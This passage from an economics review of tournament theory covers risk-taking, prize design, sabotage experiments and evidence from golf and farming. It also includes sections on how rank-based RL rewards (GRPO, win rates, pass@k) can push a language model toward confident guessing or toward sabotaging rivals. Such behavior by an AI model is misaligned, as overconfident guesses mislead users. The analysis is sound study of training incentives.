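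Kräkel's later paper replaces the lead with unequal stakes, so that one worker values winning more and therefore works harder. If risk is unlimited, the worker with less at stake takes as much as possible, which gives both workers an even chance of winning regardless of effort, so neither exerts any. That worker may even be the more risk-averse of the two, because a person who dislikes variable income can value a large prize less and so have more reason to avoid a contest of effort. If risk is limited, Kräkel shows that the usual preferences can reverse, because extra luck may widen the gap between the two efforts so much that the favorite wins more often. The reversal requires either non-quadratic effort costs or a change in the shape of the distribution of luck, because if costs are quadratic and risk only stretches the distribution, the gap in effort never grows as fast as the luck does.

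Mistaken beliefs can have a similar effect to a real lead. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) models two equal contestants who each overestimate their own ability, so both believe they are the favorite. This overconfidence helps the firm only within a range. If Ana and Ben each imagine a lead of 7 units, both play safe to protect it, and each makes an effort of 6.1 instead of the 5 that realistic workers would make at high risk. If they each imagine a lead of 3 units, they still gamble. If they each imagine a lead of 10 units, they play safe but become so complacent that effort falls to 3.7.

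### When a free choice of risk keeps effort up

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) presents a model in which contestants choose their risk freely and still work hard. It introduces the model with the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's 1829 contest for the best locomotive. Cycloped was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable, while Novelty was a new design that might have achieved unprecedented power or failed badly.

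In Kim and colleagues' model, each contestant chooses a costly level of effort and may add any zero-mean noise that keeps output from falling below zero. They prove that a firm dividing a fixed budget among the ranks maximizes average effort by giving everything to the winner, whenever the cost function is regular. A cost function is regular if marginal cost rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction only once.

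A contest between two workers shows why they still make an effort. Suppose the winner gets 200 and the loser nothing, and the cost of effort is the same as before. In equilibrium, each worker makes an effort of 10 and adds noise that makes every output between 0 and 20 equally likely. Against such a rival, an output of y wins with probability y/20, so each extra unit adds 10 to the expected prize, the same as a piece rate of 10 would pay. Neither worker can gain by changing the noise, because the expected prize depends only on average output, which only effort can raise.

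More generally, if n contestants compete for a total of V, the last gets nothing and marginal cost rises throughout, effort satisfies

μ · C′(μ) = V/n

The division of the prize does not appear in this equation, so winner-take-all produces the same average output as the alternatives. The division does change the spread of outputs. If eight contestants compete for one prize, half of their outputs fall below a sixteenth of the average, while a few reach up to eight times the average. If everyone except the person in last place gets an equal share of the prize, average output is the same, but no output exceeds the average by more than a seventh. A firm that dislikes variable results may therefore prefer to share the prize. If marginal cost falls over some relevant range, winner-take-all produces strictly more effort.

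Risk helps these contestants because it lets them vary their output at a lower cost of effort. If the top prize is large, a contestant wants a chance at a very high output. In a contest without noise, they can get it only by working extremely hard on some occasions and hardly at all on others. With the cost of effort from the worked example, alternating between efforts of 0 and 20 has an average cost of 100. A steady effort of 10 plus a gamble between 0 and 20 produces the same outputs at a cost of 50. This is why winner-take-all produces the least effort in earlier models without risk-taking when the marginal cost of effort rises, and why the option to take risks without extra effort removes that disadvantage.

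Several assumptions separate this result from Hvide's. Kim and colleagues let contestants choose noise of any shape, while Hvide's contestants choose only how widely a given kind of luck spreads. Kim and colleagues also have contestants choose effort and noise together, so nobody can use visible risk to make a rival work less. The most important difference is probably that Kim and colleagues don't let output fall below zero. Without that floor, a worker who made no effort could take a 99% chance of an output of 1,000 and a 1% chance of −99,000. The average would still be zero, and an output of −99,000 would be no worse for the worker than any other losing output. With the floor, a worker who makes no effort has an output of zero for certain, so gambling requires some effort.

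The tie also depends on there being no cost to changing the level of risk. If adding noise is costly and the marginal cost rises throughout, winner-take-all produces the least effort, and sharing the prize among all but the last-place contestant produces the most. If reducing noise is costly, as in a factory that has to prevent errors, winner-take-all is strictly best.

When contestants cannot choose how much risk to take, the prizes that maximize effort depend on how often extreme luck occurs. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that a single prize for first place maximizes effort when luck is normally distributed. When luck is heavy-tailed, as in book or film sales, the winner is often so far ahead that a little more effort would not have changed who came first. Rewarding several ranks then produces more effort, and in the extreme case the best scheme rewards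 every rank but the last.

### How the prize rule favors safety or risk

A language model has no effort to save, so the part of this theory that applies to it most directly is the effect of risk on winning. That effect depends on which ranks win. Suppose seven rivals have outputs that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A contestant can have either a guaranteed output of 0.5 or an equal chance of 0 or 1.

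| Who gets a prize | Chance with a certain 0.5 | Chance with the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best of eight | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| The best two | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| The best four | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The best six | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| All but the last | 0.992 | 0.5 |

With a score of 0.5, the contestant finishes first only if all seven rivals score lower, which happens once in 128 contests. The coin flip finishes first whenever it lands on 1, which is half the time. If only the last contestant misses out, a score of 0.5 misses out once in 128 contests and the coin flip misses out half the time. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* states the general rule that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half the contestants win and a safer one when more than half do.

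Both options have the same expected win rate against these rivals, 0.5. A win rate gives equal weight to each rival beaten, so it rises linearly with output between 0 and 1, and risk makes no difference. Rewarding each response for its average result against its groupmates therefore treats risk very differently from rewarding only the best response, even though both schemes compare the same responses.

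The rule also affects how well a contest identifies the best candidates. According to *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), large rewards and a low chance of winning increase the incentive to gamble, particularly for weaker candidates. An employer who admits more candidates or raises the standard may therefore learn less about who is best.

### A confident guess or a hedged answer

The line in the last example is straight because the rivals' outputs are evenly spread. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve, even against a single opponent. Suppose the opponent scores 0. A response that always scores 1 wins 73% of the time, while an even gamble on 3 or −1, which also averages 1, wins 61%. Scoring 3 instead of 1 raises the chance of winning by only 22 percentage points, because 73% is already high, while scoring −1 lowers it by 46.

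Below the opponent's score, the curve bends the other way. A response that is certain to score 1 point below its opponent wins 27% of the time, while one with an even chance of scoring 1 point above or 3 points below wins 39%. A contestant should therefore play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. An even gamble makes no difference when its average equals the opponent's score. Small gambles have little effect at any score. For a response that leads by 1 point, a gamble of half a point either way lowers its chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

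Suppose a user asks for the year of an obscure treaty. The policy can name one year, which is right half the time, or give a range and admit that it is unsure. A judge who knows the year scores a right guess 3, a wrong guess −1 and the hedged answer 1. Against a vague opponent that scores 0, the leads are the figures above, and the hedged answer wins more often. Against a better opponent that scores 2, every lead is two points lower, and the guess wins more often, 39% of the time compared with 27% for the hedged answer.

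The choice of opponent in training could thus affect how often a model guesses. The win rate favors hedging when a policy has moved ahead of a fixed reference model, and guessing when it trains against a stronger model's answers. When the opponent is a frozen copy of the policy, an average response is neither ahead nor behind, so the win rate does little to favor either. If the reward goes only to the best of eight responses and the other seven hedge, a guess wins half the time, while another hedged answer wins one time in eight.

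An absolute score of this kind would not favor either answer, because both average 1. Subtracting the group average, as RLOO does, leaves this unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can favor one of them. Suppose that seven groupmates all score 0. GRPO then gives the eighth response an advantage of 2.65 for any positive score and −2.65 for any negative score. The hedged answer gets 2.65 every time, while the guess averages zero. If the groupmates all score 2, the hedged answer gets −2.65 every time and the guess again averages zero. This case is extreme, because real groupmates' scores differ, but it shows that GRPO can reward safety in leaders and risk in trailing responses even when the judge's scores are absolute.

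Such incentives can have sources other than comparison. If a developer gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or hedged one, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than a hedge. A judge may also like confident answers and not check the year. The guess then gets a higher score whether or not it is right, so it is not a gamble in the theory's sense. Overconfident answers are therefore weak evidence of tournament incentives unless the developer can rule out these other causes.

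### Risk and variety

In the theory of risk-taking, risk is uncertainty about how well one kind of response will do. Variety means that a policy gives different responses when sampled several times on the same prompt. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a wide range of scores.

The risk a policy takes is different from the variety in its outputs. A policy that always names the same year for a treaty takes a large risk with no variety, while one that hedges in a hundred different wordings takes almost no risk. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction in models of contests, between a contestant who varies effort and knows the level each time, and one who works steadily and leaves the result to chance.

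Training treats the two differently. Suppose a policy gives two answers to a prompt equally often, one that always scores 3 and one that always scores −1. Against an opponent that scores 0, its win rate is 61%, the same as for the gamble. But because the answers are distinguishable, training can make the better one more likely, and the win rate rises toward 95% as the worse one disappears. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate of a mixture is the average of the win rates of its parts, so a policy gains nothing from mixing itself.

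On questions about obscure dates, like the treaty question, the policy cannot keep only its successful guesses because it cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. If it cannot learn the facts, training can only reinforce a habit of guessing or of hedging. Each habit produces its full range of results, so the curve of the win rate matters.

Several responses may also take the same risk. If all eight name the same year, they are all right or all wrong, so the risk is a common shock that does not affect their ranking. If seven make the same guess and the eighth hedges, the eighth beats all of them half the time, so in a winner-take-all contest it does as well as a lone guess among hedged answers. Rank rewards favor independent gambles, which a group can make only if its responses differ.

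### Rewards for the best of several samples

Some developers want only one success from a set of attempts, for example when a program can test each proposed solution and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is right. If each is right independently with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

The counterpart of pass@k for scores that can take many values is max@k, the expected score of the best of k responses. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that the usual practice of rewarding each sample separately neglects what the samples achieve as a set. Its method transforms the rewards of a batch so that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes pass@k or max@k.

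*POPE* (2026), a study of training on hard reasoning problems, uses the version for right and wrong answers. Suppose that the developer samples n responses, of which c are right. The share of all possible subsets of size k that contain at least one right answer is an unbiased estimate of pass@k:

ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the update, a right answer gets the weight k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n times ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1), because it shares in the success of any subset in which another response is right. With k = 1, a right answer gets 1/n and a wrong one nothing, which is the ordinary reward.

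With eight responses and k = 4, a single right answer gets a weight of 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.21. If four are right, each gets 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.49. The advantage of being right falls from 0.29 to 0.01, whereas with k = 1 it is 0.125 in both cases. With k = 4, the update therefore concentrates on prompts that the policy rarely solves. *POPE* tests this as a remedy for what it calls ray interference, in which further progress on problems a policy can already solve competes with progress on new ones.

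These rewards resemble winner-take-all prizes because only the best response counts. The resemblance is clearest if each response gets credit for what it adds to the set. Let r be its score and M the best score among the other k − 1 responses. Without this response the maximum is M, and with it the maximum is the larger of r and M, so its contribution is

max(r − M, 0)

A response that is not the best contributes nothing. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses the average contribution, called the expected improvement, to analyze how max@k training assigns credit. M serves as a baseline, so subtracting it does not change the average update.

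Unlike the prize in a rank-order tournament, this reward depends on the winner's margin, and it creates no built-in incentive for sabotage if training follows its true gradient. It still rewards gambling. Against seven groupmates whose scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a guaranteed score of 0.5 adds 0.0005 to the maximum on average, while a coin flip between 0 and 1 adds 0.0625, or 128 times as much. The gambling need not be a fault, because a developer who can recognize and keep the best result loses nothing from the failures, like the sponsor of a design contest who builds only the winning entry.

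Best-of-k rewards also encourage variety, unlike a win rate against a fixed opponent. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right otherwise, and the policy cannot tell which is right for a given question. If it submits one answer, it should always choose A. If it submits two, always choosing A still succeeds only 60% of the time, because the second copy adds nothing. Choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, independently for each response, raises pass@2 to 76%, the most that independent sampling can achieve. But a user who receives only one response from this policy gets a right answer 52% of the time instead of 60%.

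## Laboratory experiments with people

The models of effort, sabotage and risk-taking assume that contestants work out exactly how each choice would change their chances of winning. Economists test this assumption by paying volunteers, usually students, to compete under controlled rules. In most of these experiments, subjects choose a number that represents effort instead of doing real work. Each subject pays a cost that rises with the number chosen, and a computer then adds a random number to it and awards the prizes. Because the experimenters set the cost and the distribution of the random numbers, they can calculate the equilibrium effort and compare it with what people choose.

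### Average effort and its variation

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran the first laboratory experiment on rank-order tournaments, reported in *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987). They set the prizes and piece rates so that theory predicted the same effort in tournaments as under piece rates. Andersson, Holm and Wengström report in *Grind or Gamble?* (2016) that average effort was about the same, but individual choices varied more in the tournaments. The averages were generally close to the prediction, with some exceptions. According to Agranov and Tergiman's *Incentives and Compensation Schemes* (2011), subjects in some of the tournaments chose extremely low effort, as if they had given up, but did not do so under piece rates. Agranov and Tergiman also find that in later experiments piece rates reliably produce the predicted effort, while results for tournaments vary.

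One likely reason is that people in a tournament, unlike those paid a piece rate, have to guess how much effort their rival will choose. In the earlier worked example, Ana's best effort is 10 if she expects Ben to choose 10, but about 6.5 if she expects him to do nothing. Two people with different expectations can therefore choose different efforts without either miscalculating.

Unequal ability adds to the variation. In a 1992 experiment by Schotter and Weigelt, some subjects with higher costs of effort gave up, even though they would have competed in equilibrium. Wu, Roe and Sporleder, in *Mixed Tournaments, Common Shocks, and Disincentives*, also found that mixing abilities weakened incentives, though less than they had predicted.

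Song and Houser (2023), in *Asymmetric Shocks in Contests*, tested Lazear and Rosen's prediction that the distribution of luck does not affect effort if the firm adjusts the prize spread correctly. They compared uniformly distributed luck with luck that is occasionally very bad and found no significant difference in average effort. This agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than finding a predicted difference would be, because subjects who ignored the details of the contest could produce the same result.

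### Contests with a common shock

Most experiments leave out common shocks because these shocks cannot change the ranking. Agranov and Tergiman included one to see whether it changes behavior. They assigned each of 184 students at New York University to a piece rate, a two-person tournament, or a scheme that paid for the student's own output minus part of the rival's. Students played 80 rounds against changing opponents, choosing an effort e between 0 and 55 at a cost of e²/110 tokens.

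The common shock was always equally likely to fall anywhere between −27 and 27. Idiosyncratic noise ranged from −24 to 24 in half the rounds and from −14 to 14 in the other half. Agranov and Tergiman recalculated the best version of each scheme for each range. With the narrower range, the third scheme subtracted 79% of the rival's output, the fraction derived earlier as minimizing noise. The table compares predicted effort with average effort in the last 20 rounds of each condition.

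| Scheme | Wide private noise: predicted | Wide: chosen | Narrow private noise: predicted | Narrow: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 31 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| Tournament | 27 | 26 | 41 | 25 |
| Own output minus part of the rival's | 36 | 38 | 45 | 39 |

The scheme that subtracted part of the rival's output produced the most effort in both conditions, which supports Holmstrom's view that a firm should use comparison for the information it provides. The tournament did worst when most of the luck was shared, although in theory it should have an advantage over the piece rate in that case. An employer would have expected to lose about 2 tokens per pair instead of earning 29, because the prizes stay the same however little the contestants produce.

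The prizes may explain much of this result, which Agranov and Tergiman call surprising. With narrow private noise, the winner received 36.7 tokens and the loser 16.0. The predicted effort costs 15 tokens, so two contestants who both choose it net about 11.4 on average. If one of them chooses zero instead, that contestant keeps the full 16.0. He always loses, because a difference in luck of at most 28 cannot make up an effort gap of 41, but he pays nothing for effort. The predicted effort is therefore not an equilibrium. Too little luck causes the same problem in Lazear and Rosen's model, and the subjects who chose zero throughout were not necessarily making a mistake. The payment rule, which Agranov and Tergiman designed to make subjects risk-averse, made the certain 16.0 even more attractive.

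The result is therefore poor evidence that shared luck confuses people. Wu and colleagues held total uncertainty fixed and increased the common shock's share of it, and their subjects also put in less than the equilibrium effort. But this change also reduces private luck, so it may have made giving up more attractive in their experiment too. Wu and Roe (2003), who study contracts between farmers and processors, reached a conclusion more favorable to the theory. They suggested that banning tournaments would generally help both sides, except when common shocks are large.

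Agranov and Tergiman also let 47 new subjects choose among three pay schemes, with terms that should have made them equally attractive. Before playing, 26 chose the scheme that subtracted part of the rival's output, 12 the piece rate and 9 the tournament. After 20 rounds of each, the numbers were 28, 9 and 10. Subjects therefore showed no general dislike of comparison, even when a rival's success directly reduced their pay.

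### Sabotage and the prize spread

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied 336 students in groups of four. In each group, one student acted as the employer and chose how to divide a total of 300 or 600 tokens among the other three. The employer could pay everyone equally or offer a larger prize for the highest output, with a prize spread of 48, 96, 144 or 192. Each contestant then chose an effort e, at a cost of e²/70, and a level of sabotage s, at a cost of s²/20. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds.

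A wider prize spread increased both effort and sabotage, as Lazear predicted, but by less than in equilibrium. Compared with equal pay, a spread of 192 should have raised effort by 56 and sabotage by 16, but the actual increases were about 21 and 8. Each contestant had two rivals who could sabotage, so sabotage cancelled nearly 80% of the extra effort. Output rose by about 5 instead of 24, and the increase was not statistically significant.

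The employers were also subjects and chose the spread themselves, often after seeing how their group behaved, so groups with wide spreads may have differed from the others in ways the analysis does not capture. The experimenters did control whether sabotage was possible. Employers offered unequal prizes in 59% of rounds when it was possible and in about 85% when it was not. They thus compressed pay in response to possible sabotage, much as Lazear expected firms to do.

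Harbring and Irlenbusch also varied the wording and whether participants could communicate. In the neutral version, contestants chose "number A" and "number B". In another version, the instructions described employers, employees, work and sabotage. In a third version, with neutral wording, all four members of a group could send messages to the whole group.

| Average result | Neutral wording | Workplace wording | Neutral wording with chat |
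|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage, all rounds | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Sabotage under equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Sabotage under unequal prizes | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Output | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Share of rounds with equal pay | 29% | 29% | 60% |

Calling the act "sabotage" in the instructions reduced it overall, but the drop under unequal prizes, from 11.0 to 9.9, was not significant. The reduction was clearer under equal pay, where sabotage earned subjects nothing. Subjects may have disliked the word, or some may not have understood what "number B" did to other people until the instructions named it. The workplace version also changed several other words, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "sabotage".

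When groups could chat, they often agreed that the employer would pay everyone the same high wage and that the workers would work hard without sabotage. Sabotage fell under each type of contract, and the switch to equal pay accounts for only about a third of the overall fall. The effects of chat on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody could punish a broken promise.

Chowdhury and Gürtler cite nine laboratory studies, including this one, as evidence that sabotage occurs in contests. Harbring took part in five of them, so the studies are not fully independent. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, a contestant could destroy all of a rival's output or leave it alone, and employers again chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible. Harbring and Irlenbusch found in earlier experiments that the number of contestants had virtually no effect on behavior. This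 result does not contradict Konrad's argument that additional rivals dilute the benefit of sabotage, because laboratory sabotage usually harms every rival at once.

### Rating each other's envelopes

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students work in groups of eight. For 30 minutes, each student completed and printed form letters, addressed envelopes by hand and filled them. The students then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter did the same, as did a postal worker with no stake in the result.

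Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. The tournament added $25 for the student with the highest adjusted output. When only the experimenter's assessment counted, the bonus raised output by 1.1 envelopes per person, a marginally significant increase. When the students' ratings of one another also counted, output was about 2.5 envelopes lower than in the first tournament, and lower than under the piece rate. Quality also fell slightly. Students credited each other with about two fewer adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did.

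Students seem to have worked less because they expected unfair ratings. Only 60% of those in the tournament with peer ratings expected others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Carpenter and colleagues asked about these expectations after the work was over, so some students may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. But working less would be a reasonable response, because an extra envelope is worth less if colleagues may not count it.

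Students also underrated each other by almost one adjusted envelope in the tournament where their ratings did not affect anyone's pay, whereas they tended to be generous under the piece rate. Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the underrating in the tournament with peer ratings to an emotional reaction to competition, and the rest to strategy. This division is rough because it assumes that the two effects are additive, and the underrating without a financial motive was only marginally significant.

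### Paying for a wider spread of luck

Most contest experiments let people choose only their effort, according to Andersson and colleagues, who cite a 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta. Andersson and colleagues also let people buy risk. They divided 237 people in Copenhagen into groups of three and explained the choices using the example of an old cannon. Effort moved the cannon forward, so every shot landed farther. Risk lengthened its barrel, which made very long and very short shots more likely.

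Each contestant's output was effort plus luck, which was equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50. Contestants could choose an effort of up to 30 and could widen the range of luck by up to 30 in each direction. Choosing x units of either cost x²/20 Danish kroner. The prizes always totaled 360 kroner. Every group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes, in varying order.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted effort | Chosen effort | Predicted widening | Chosen widening |
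|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

As predicted, people took significantly more risk under winner-take-all than under each of the other schemes, but the difference was only 0.7 to 1.7 units, compared with a predicted 10. People took most of the risk even where it should not have benefited them. Some of this was probably error, since nobody could choose less than zero and every mistake raised the average. People took less risk as they gained experience. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also took less risk, except under winner-take-all, where taking risk is optimal in theory.

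Effort also responded weakly. Average effort was close to the prediction in the two schemes where the prediction was 18, but the averages for all four schemes lay between 13.8 and 17.5, near the middle of the permitted range. The agreement may therefore partly reflect a preference for middling numbers. Winner-take-all produced no more effort than the scheme that penalized only last place, and effort varied more within its groups, with an average standard deviation of 8.3 compared with 6.1.

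Nieken tested Hvide's prediction that contestants use risk to avoid work. In her experiment, which Andersson and colleagues describe, pairs of subjects first chose high or low risk and then chose their effort. Those who chose high risk did work less. But after 27 rounds, about half the choices were still for low risk, although high risk was the better choice in theory. Subjects also adjusted their effort to their own risk but not to their opponent's. This weakens the implicit collusion in Hvide's model, because one contestant's choice of high risk does not lead the other to work less.

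Other experiments fit the theory of favorites and underdogs better. Vandegrift and Brown found that subjects who had lost early rounds were especially likely to choose a riskier strategy. When Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck made one contestant stronger and let one of the two choose the level of risk, the results mostly matched their predictions. Eriksen and Kvaløy, however, found that subjects took considerable risks in a contest where any risk was a mistake. Subjects took more risk when they learned what the previous winner had done and when there were more contestants.

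### Prizes and human motives

These experiments can establish cause and effect when the experimenter assigns the prizes. Adding a $25 bonus or changing the reward for second place alters the incentives but not the task, and because the costs are known, researchers can tell a weak reaction from a weak incentive. The effect sizes are harder to generalize. Harbring and Irlenbusch set the cost of sabotage themselves, and their subjects could not be fired or prosecuted for it. Their sessions lasted about two hours and paid an average of €19.40, so researchers can learn little from them about how often employees sabotage colleagues over a career.

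A second difficulty is that people do not compete only for prizes. Chowdhury and Gürtler reserve the word sabotage for harm that brings the saboteur a material benefit, and distinguish it from spite and from punishing someone for unfairness. In the laboratory these motives overlap. With neutral wording and equal pay, Harbring and Irlenbusch's subjects chose an average sabotage level of 5.7, about half the level under unequal prizes, even though sabotage cost them money and could not win them anything. Spite, retaliation for earlier rounds, error and curiosity could all have contributed.

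Several other results depend on human motives. When the employer in that experiment chose the higher total pay, effort rose by about 9 units although the incentive to win had not changed. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret this as contestants returning a favor. Sabotage did not fall, perhaps because giving it up would have reduced a contestant's own chance of winning. The agreements made in chat relied on promises and the prospect of future rounds. In the cannon experiment, people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task were less likely to rank winner-take-all as their favorite scheme, which suggests a concern for fairness.

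A policy need not have any of these motives. The group-based updates described earlier contain no term for gratitude, spite or dislike of a word, although a model trained on human writing might imitate such reactions when a prompt calls for them. The underrating of envelopes also requires contestants to score one another, which happens in training only if the policy serves as its own judge. By contrast, the response to the prize spread needs only a reward that rises when a rival does worse and an action that can make the rival do worse. The strength of that response in a policy depends on the step size, any KL penalty, and how often the policy samples the harmful action, so it can't be inferred from human inertia.

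## Evidence from workplaces, sport and fund management

In laboratory experiments, students compete for a few euros over an afternoon, usually against people they will never meet again. Studies of golfers, farmers and fund managers can show whether the theory holds when people compete for much of their income over many years. But researchers have less control outside the laboratory. They can see a golfer's score but not the effort behind it. Contestants also often choose which contests to enter, so a contest with large prizes may produce good results because it attracts good contestants.

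### Prize money in golf and running

Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, studied 39 tournaments on the 1984 men's PGA Tour, the main American professional golf circuit. Each tournament had four rounds, half the players were eliminated after the second, and the lowest total score won. Organizers divided the prize money in almost the same proportions at every tournament, so a larger purse meant larger gaps between prizes. The winner received 18% of the purse, the second-placed player 10.8% and the third 6.8%. With a purse of $400,000, second place was worth $16,000 more than third, but 22nd place was worth only about $400 more than 23rd.

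Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that an extra $100,000 in prize money was associated with scores 1.1 strokes lower, after adjusting for the course, the weather, the player's ability and the strength of the field. Almost none of this improvement came in the first two rounds. They suggest that money matters most when players are tired and struggle to concentrate. They also note that about twice as many players compete in the early rounds, which weakens each player's incentive.

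Prizes also seemed to matter within a tournament. In the last round, players who had more to gain from moving up the ranking scored better, typically by 1.0 to 1.7 strokes for each standard deviation increase in that gain. This held only for recent winners, who could enter any tournament. The other players also had to earn enough over the season to keep their place on the tour, so the prizes in a single tournament are a poor measure of their incentives. The last-round result also depends on a statistical correction. A player's position before the last round reflects how well he has been playing, so Ehrenberg and Bognanno replaced it with a prediction based on factors such as the course, the weather and the player's ability. Without this correction, many of the estimates change sign.

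The 1.1-stroke estimate is less certain than one might expect from the large number of scores, because everyone in a tournament plays the same course in much the same weather. These common shocks cancel out in the ranking but not in the scores that economists analyze. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each tournament, which left 39 observations, the estimated effect stayed the same size but was only marginally significant.

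Later studies of golf had mixed results. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited*, found a similar effect on the 1987 European tour. So did Melton and Zorn (2000), in *An empirical test of tournament theory*, on the American tour for older professionals, where no players are eliminated after the second round. But Orszag (1994), in *A new look at incentive effects and golf tournaments*, could not reproduce the effect with data from the 1992 season. Frick and Simmons (2007), in *The Allocation of Rewards in Athletic Contests*, report that Orszag suggested growing media coverage had made players more nervous. They also describe a study of the 2000 women's tour in which larger purses were associated with worse scores.

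Results from laboratory experiments are more consistent. Effort usually rises with the prize spread, though often by less than theory predicts. The golf results may vary because professionals already work close to their limit, or because tournaments with large purses differ in ways the studies don't adjust for.

Road races show how much selection can matter. According to Frick and Simmons's summary, Maloney and McCormick studied 115 races and found that doubling the prize spread was associated with times about 4% faster. In a sample of 135 races, Lynch and Zax also found faster times in races with more prize money, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for each runner's recent results. The prizes had apparently attracted faster runners without making anyone run faster. In big-city marathons, Frick and Prinz found that similar controls removed the effect of the total purse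 but not that of the prize spread. This fits Lazear and Rosen's model, in which only the spread affects effort.

### Competing against Tiger Woods

In the same model, effort falls when one contestant is much stronger than the other, unless the firm widens the spread or handicaps the contest. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, tested this prediction with Tiger Woods, who dominated men's golf in the early 2000s. When he took part, other players scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's estimate that their reduced effort earned Woods about $6 million in extra prize money between 1999 and 2006.

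A simple comparison of scores would greatly exaggerate the effect. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) report that highly ranked players scored six strokes worse in tournaments that Woods entered. But Woods chose where to play, and may have favored harder courses. When Babington and colleagues compared each player's scores with his own scores on the same course, and adjusted for the weather, the purse and the field, the gap shrank to about one stroke.

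They then looked for the same effect in women's golf and alpine skiing, which each had a dominant competitor. The table gives the estimated change in the results of highly ranked rivals when that competitor took part. The standard errors allow for luck shared by everyone in an event and for streaks in a player's form. As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error before one can rule out chance.

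| Contest | Dominant competitor | Change in rivals' results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's golf | Tiger Woods | 1.09 strokes worse | 1.03 |
| Women's golf | Annika Sörenstam | 0.57 strokes better | 0.93 |
| Men's downhill | Hermann Maier | 1.28 seconds slower | 2.16 |
| Men's super-G | Hermann Maier | 0.36 seconds slower | 1.48 |
| Men's giant slalom | Hermann Maier | 1.47 seconds slower | 2.05 |
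| Women's downhill | Lindsey Vonn | 0.93 seconds faster | 3.55 |
| Women's super-G | Lindsey Vonn | 0.68 seconds slower | 1.83 |

None of these estimates passes the test. The effect on first-round scores in men's golf is stronger, at 0.87 strokes (standard error 0.36) in the sample closest to Brown's, but it falls to 0.68 when Babington and colleagues add tournaments that she left out. They conclude that superior rivals do not discourage professional athletes. The data do not support so firm a conclusion, because the estimate for men's golf is also compatible with Brown's 0.8 strokes, and the skiing estimates are too imprecise to exclude quite large effects.

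Theory does not necessarily predict the effect in these sports. If only the winner received a prize, players with no hope of beating Woods would have little reason to try. But second place in golf pays 60% as much as first, so these players can still compete with each other for second place.

Head-to-head matches raise another problem because the score depends on both players. Frick and Simmons describe two studies of major tennis tournaments. In uneven matches between women, favorites won more games and underdogs did worse, while the study of men found the opposite. A favorite may win more games because she is better or because her opponent has stopped trying, and the score alone does not show which.

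### Chicken growers and executives

Chicken farming in the United States closely matches the theory of common shocks. A processing company supplies chicks and feed to farmers, called growers, who house and raise the birds. It pays each grower according to how their flock's production cost compares with that of other growers' flocks delivered at about the same time. A hot summer or a bad batch of feed raises everyone's costs and so has little effect on anyone's relative position.

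Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, analyzed the records of growers who supplied one such company. Changes in pay that left the prize spread the same did not affect the growers' performance, as the Lazear–Rosen model predicts. More able growers had less variable results, which fits the theory that favorites play safe. Companies also tried to handicap growers of unequal ability or keep them from competing with each other. In a companion study of risk the following year, Knoeber and Thurman calculated what growers would have earned under other contracts. The actual contracts removed most of the risk that an independent farmer would bear, mainly by protecting growers from changes in market prices and less by comparing growers with each other.

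Comparison should be just as useful for chief executives, whose companies' profits depend on the economy as well as on their decisions. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, Gibbons and Murphy (1990) studied large American companies between 1974 and 1986. For a given return to a company's own shareholders, its chief executive received a smaller pay rise and was more likely to lose the job when the stock market or the industry had done well. These results suggest that boards adjust for some of the luck that companies share, although the evidence was stronger for comparison with the market than with the industry.

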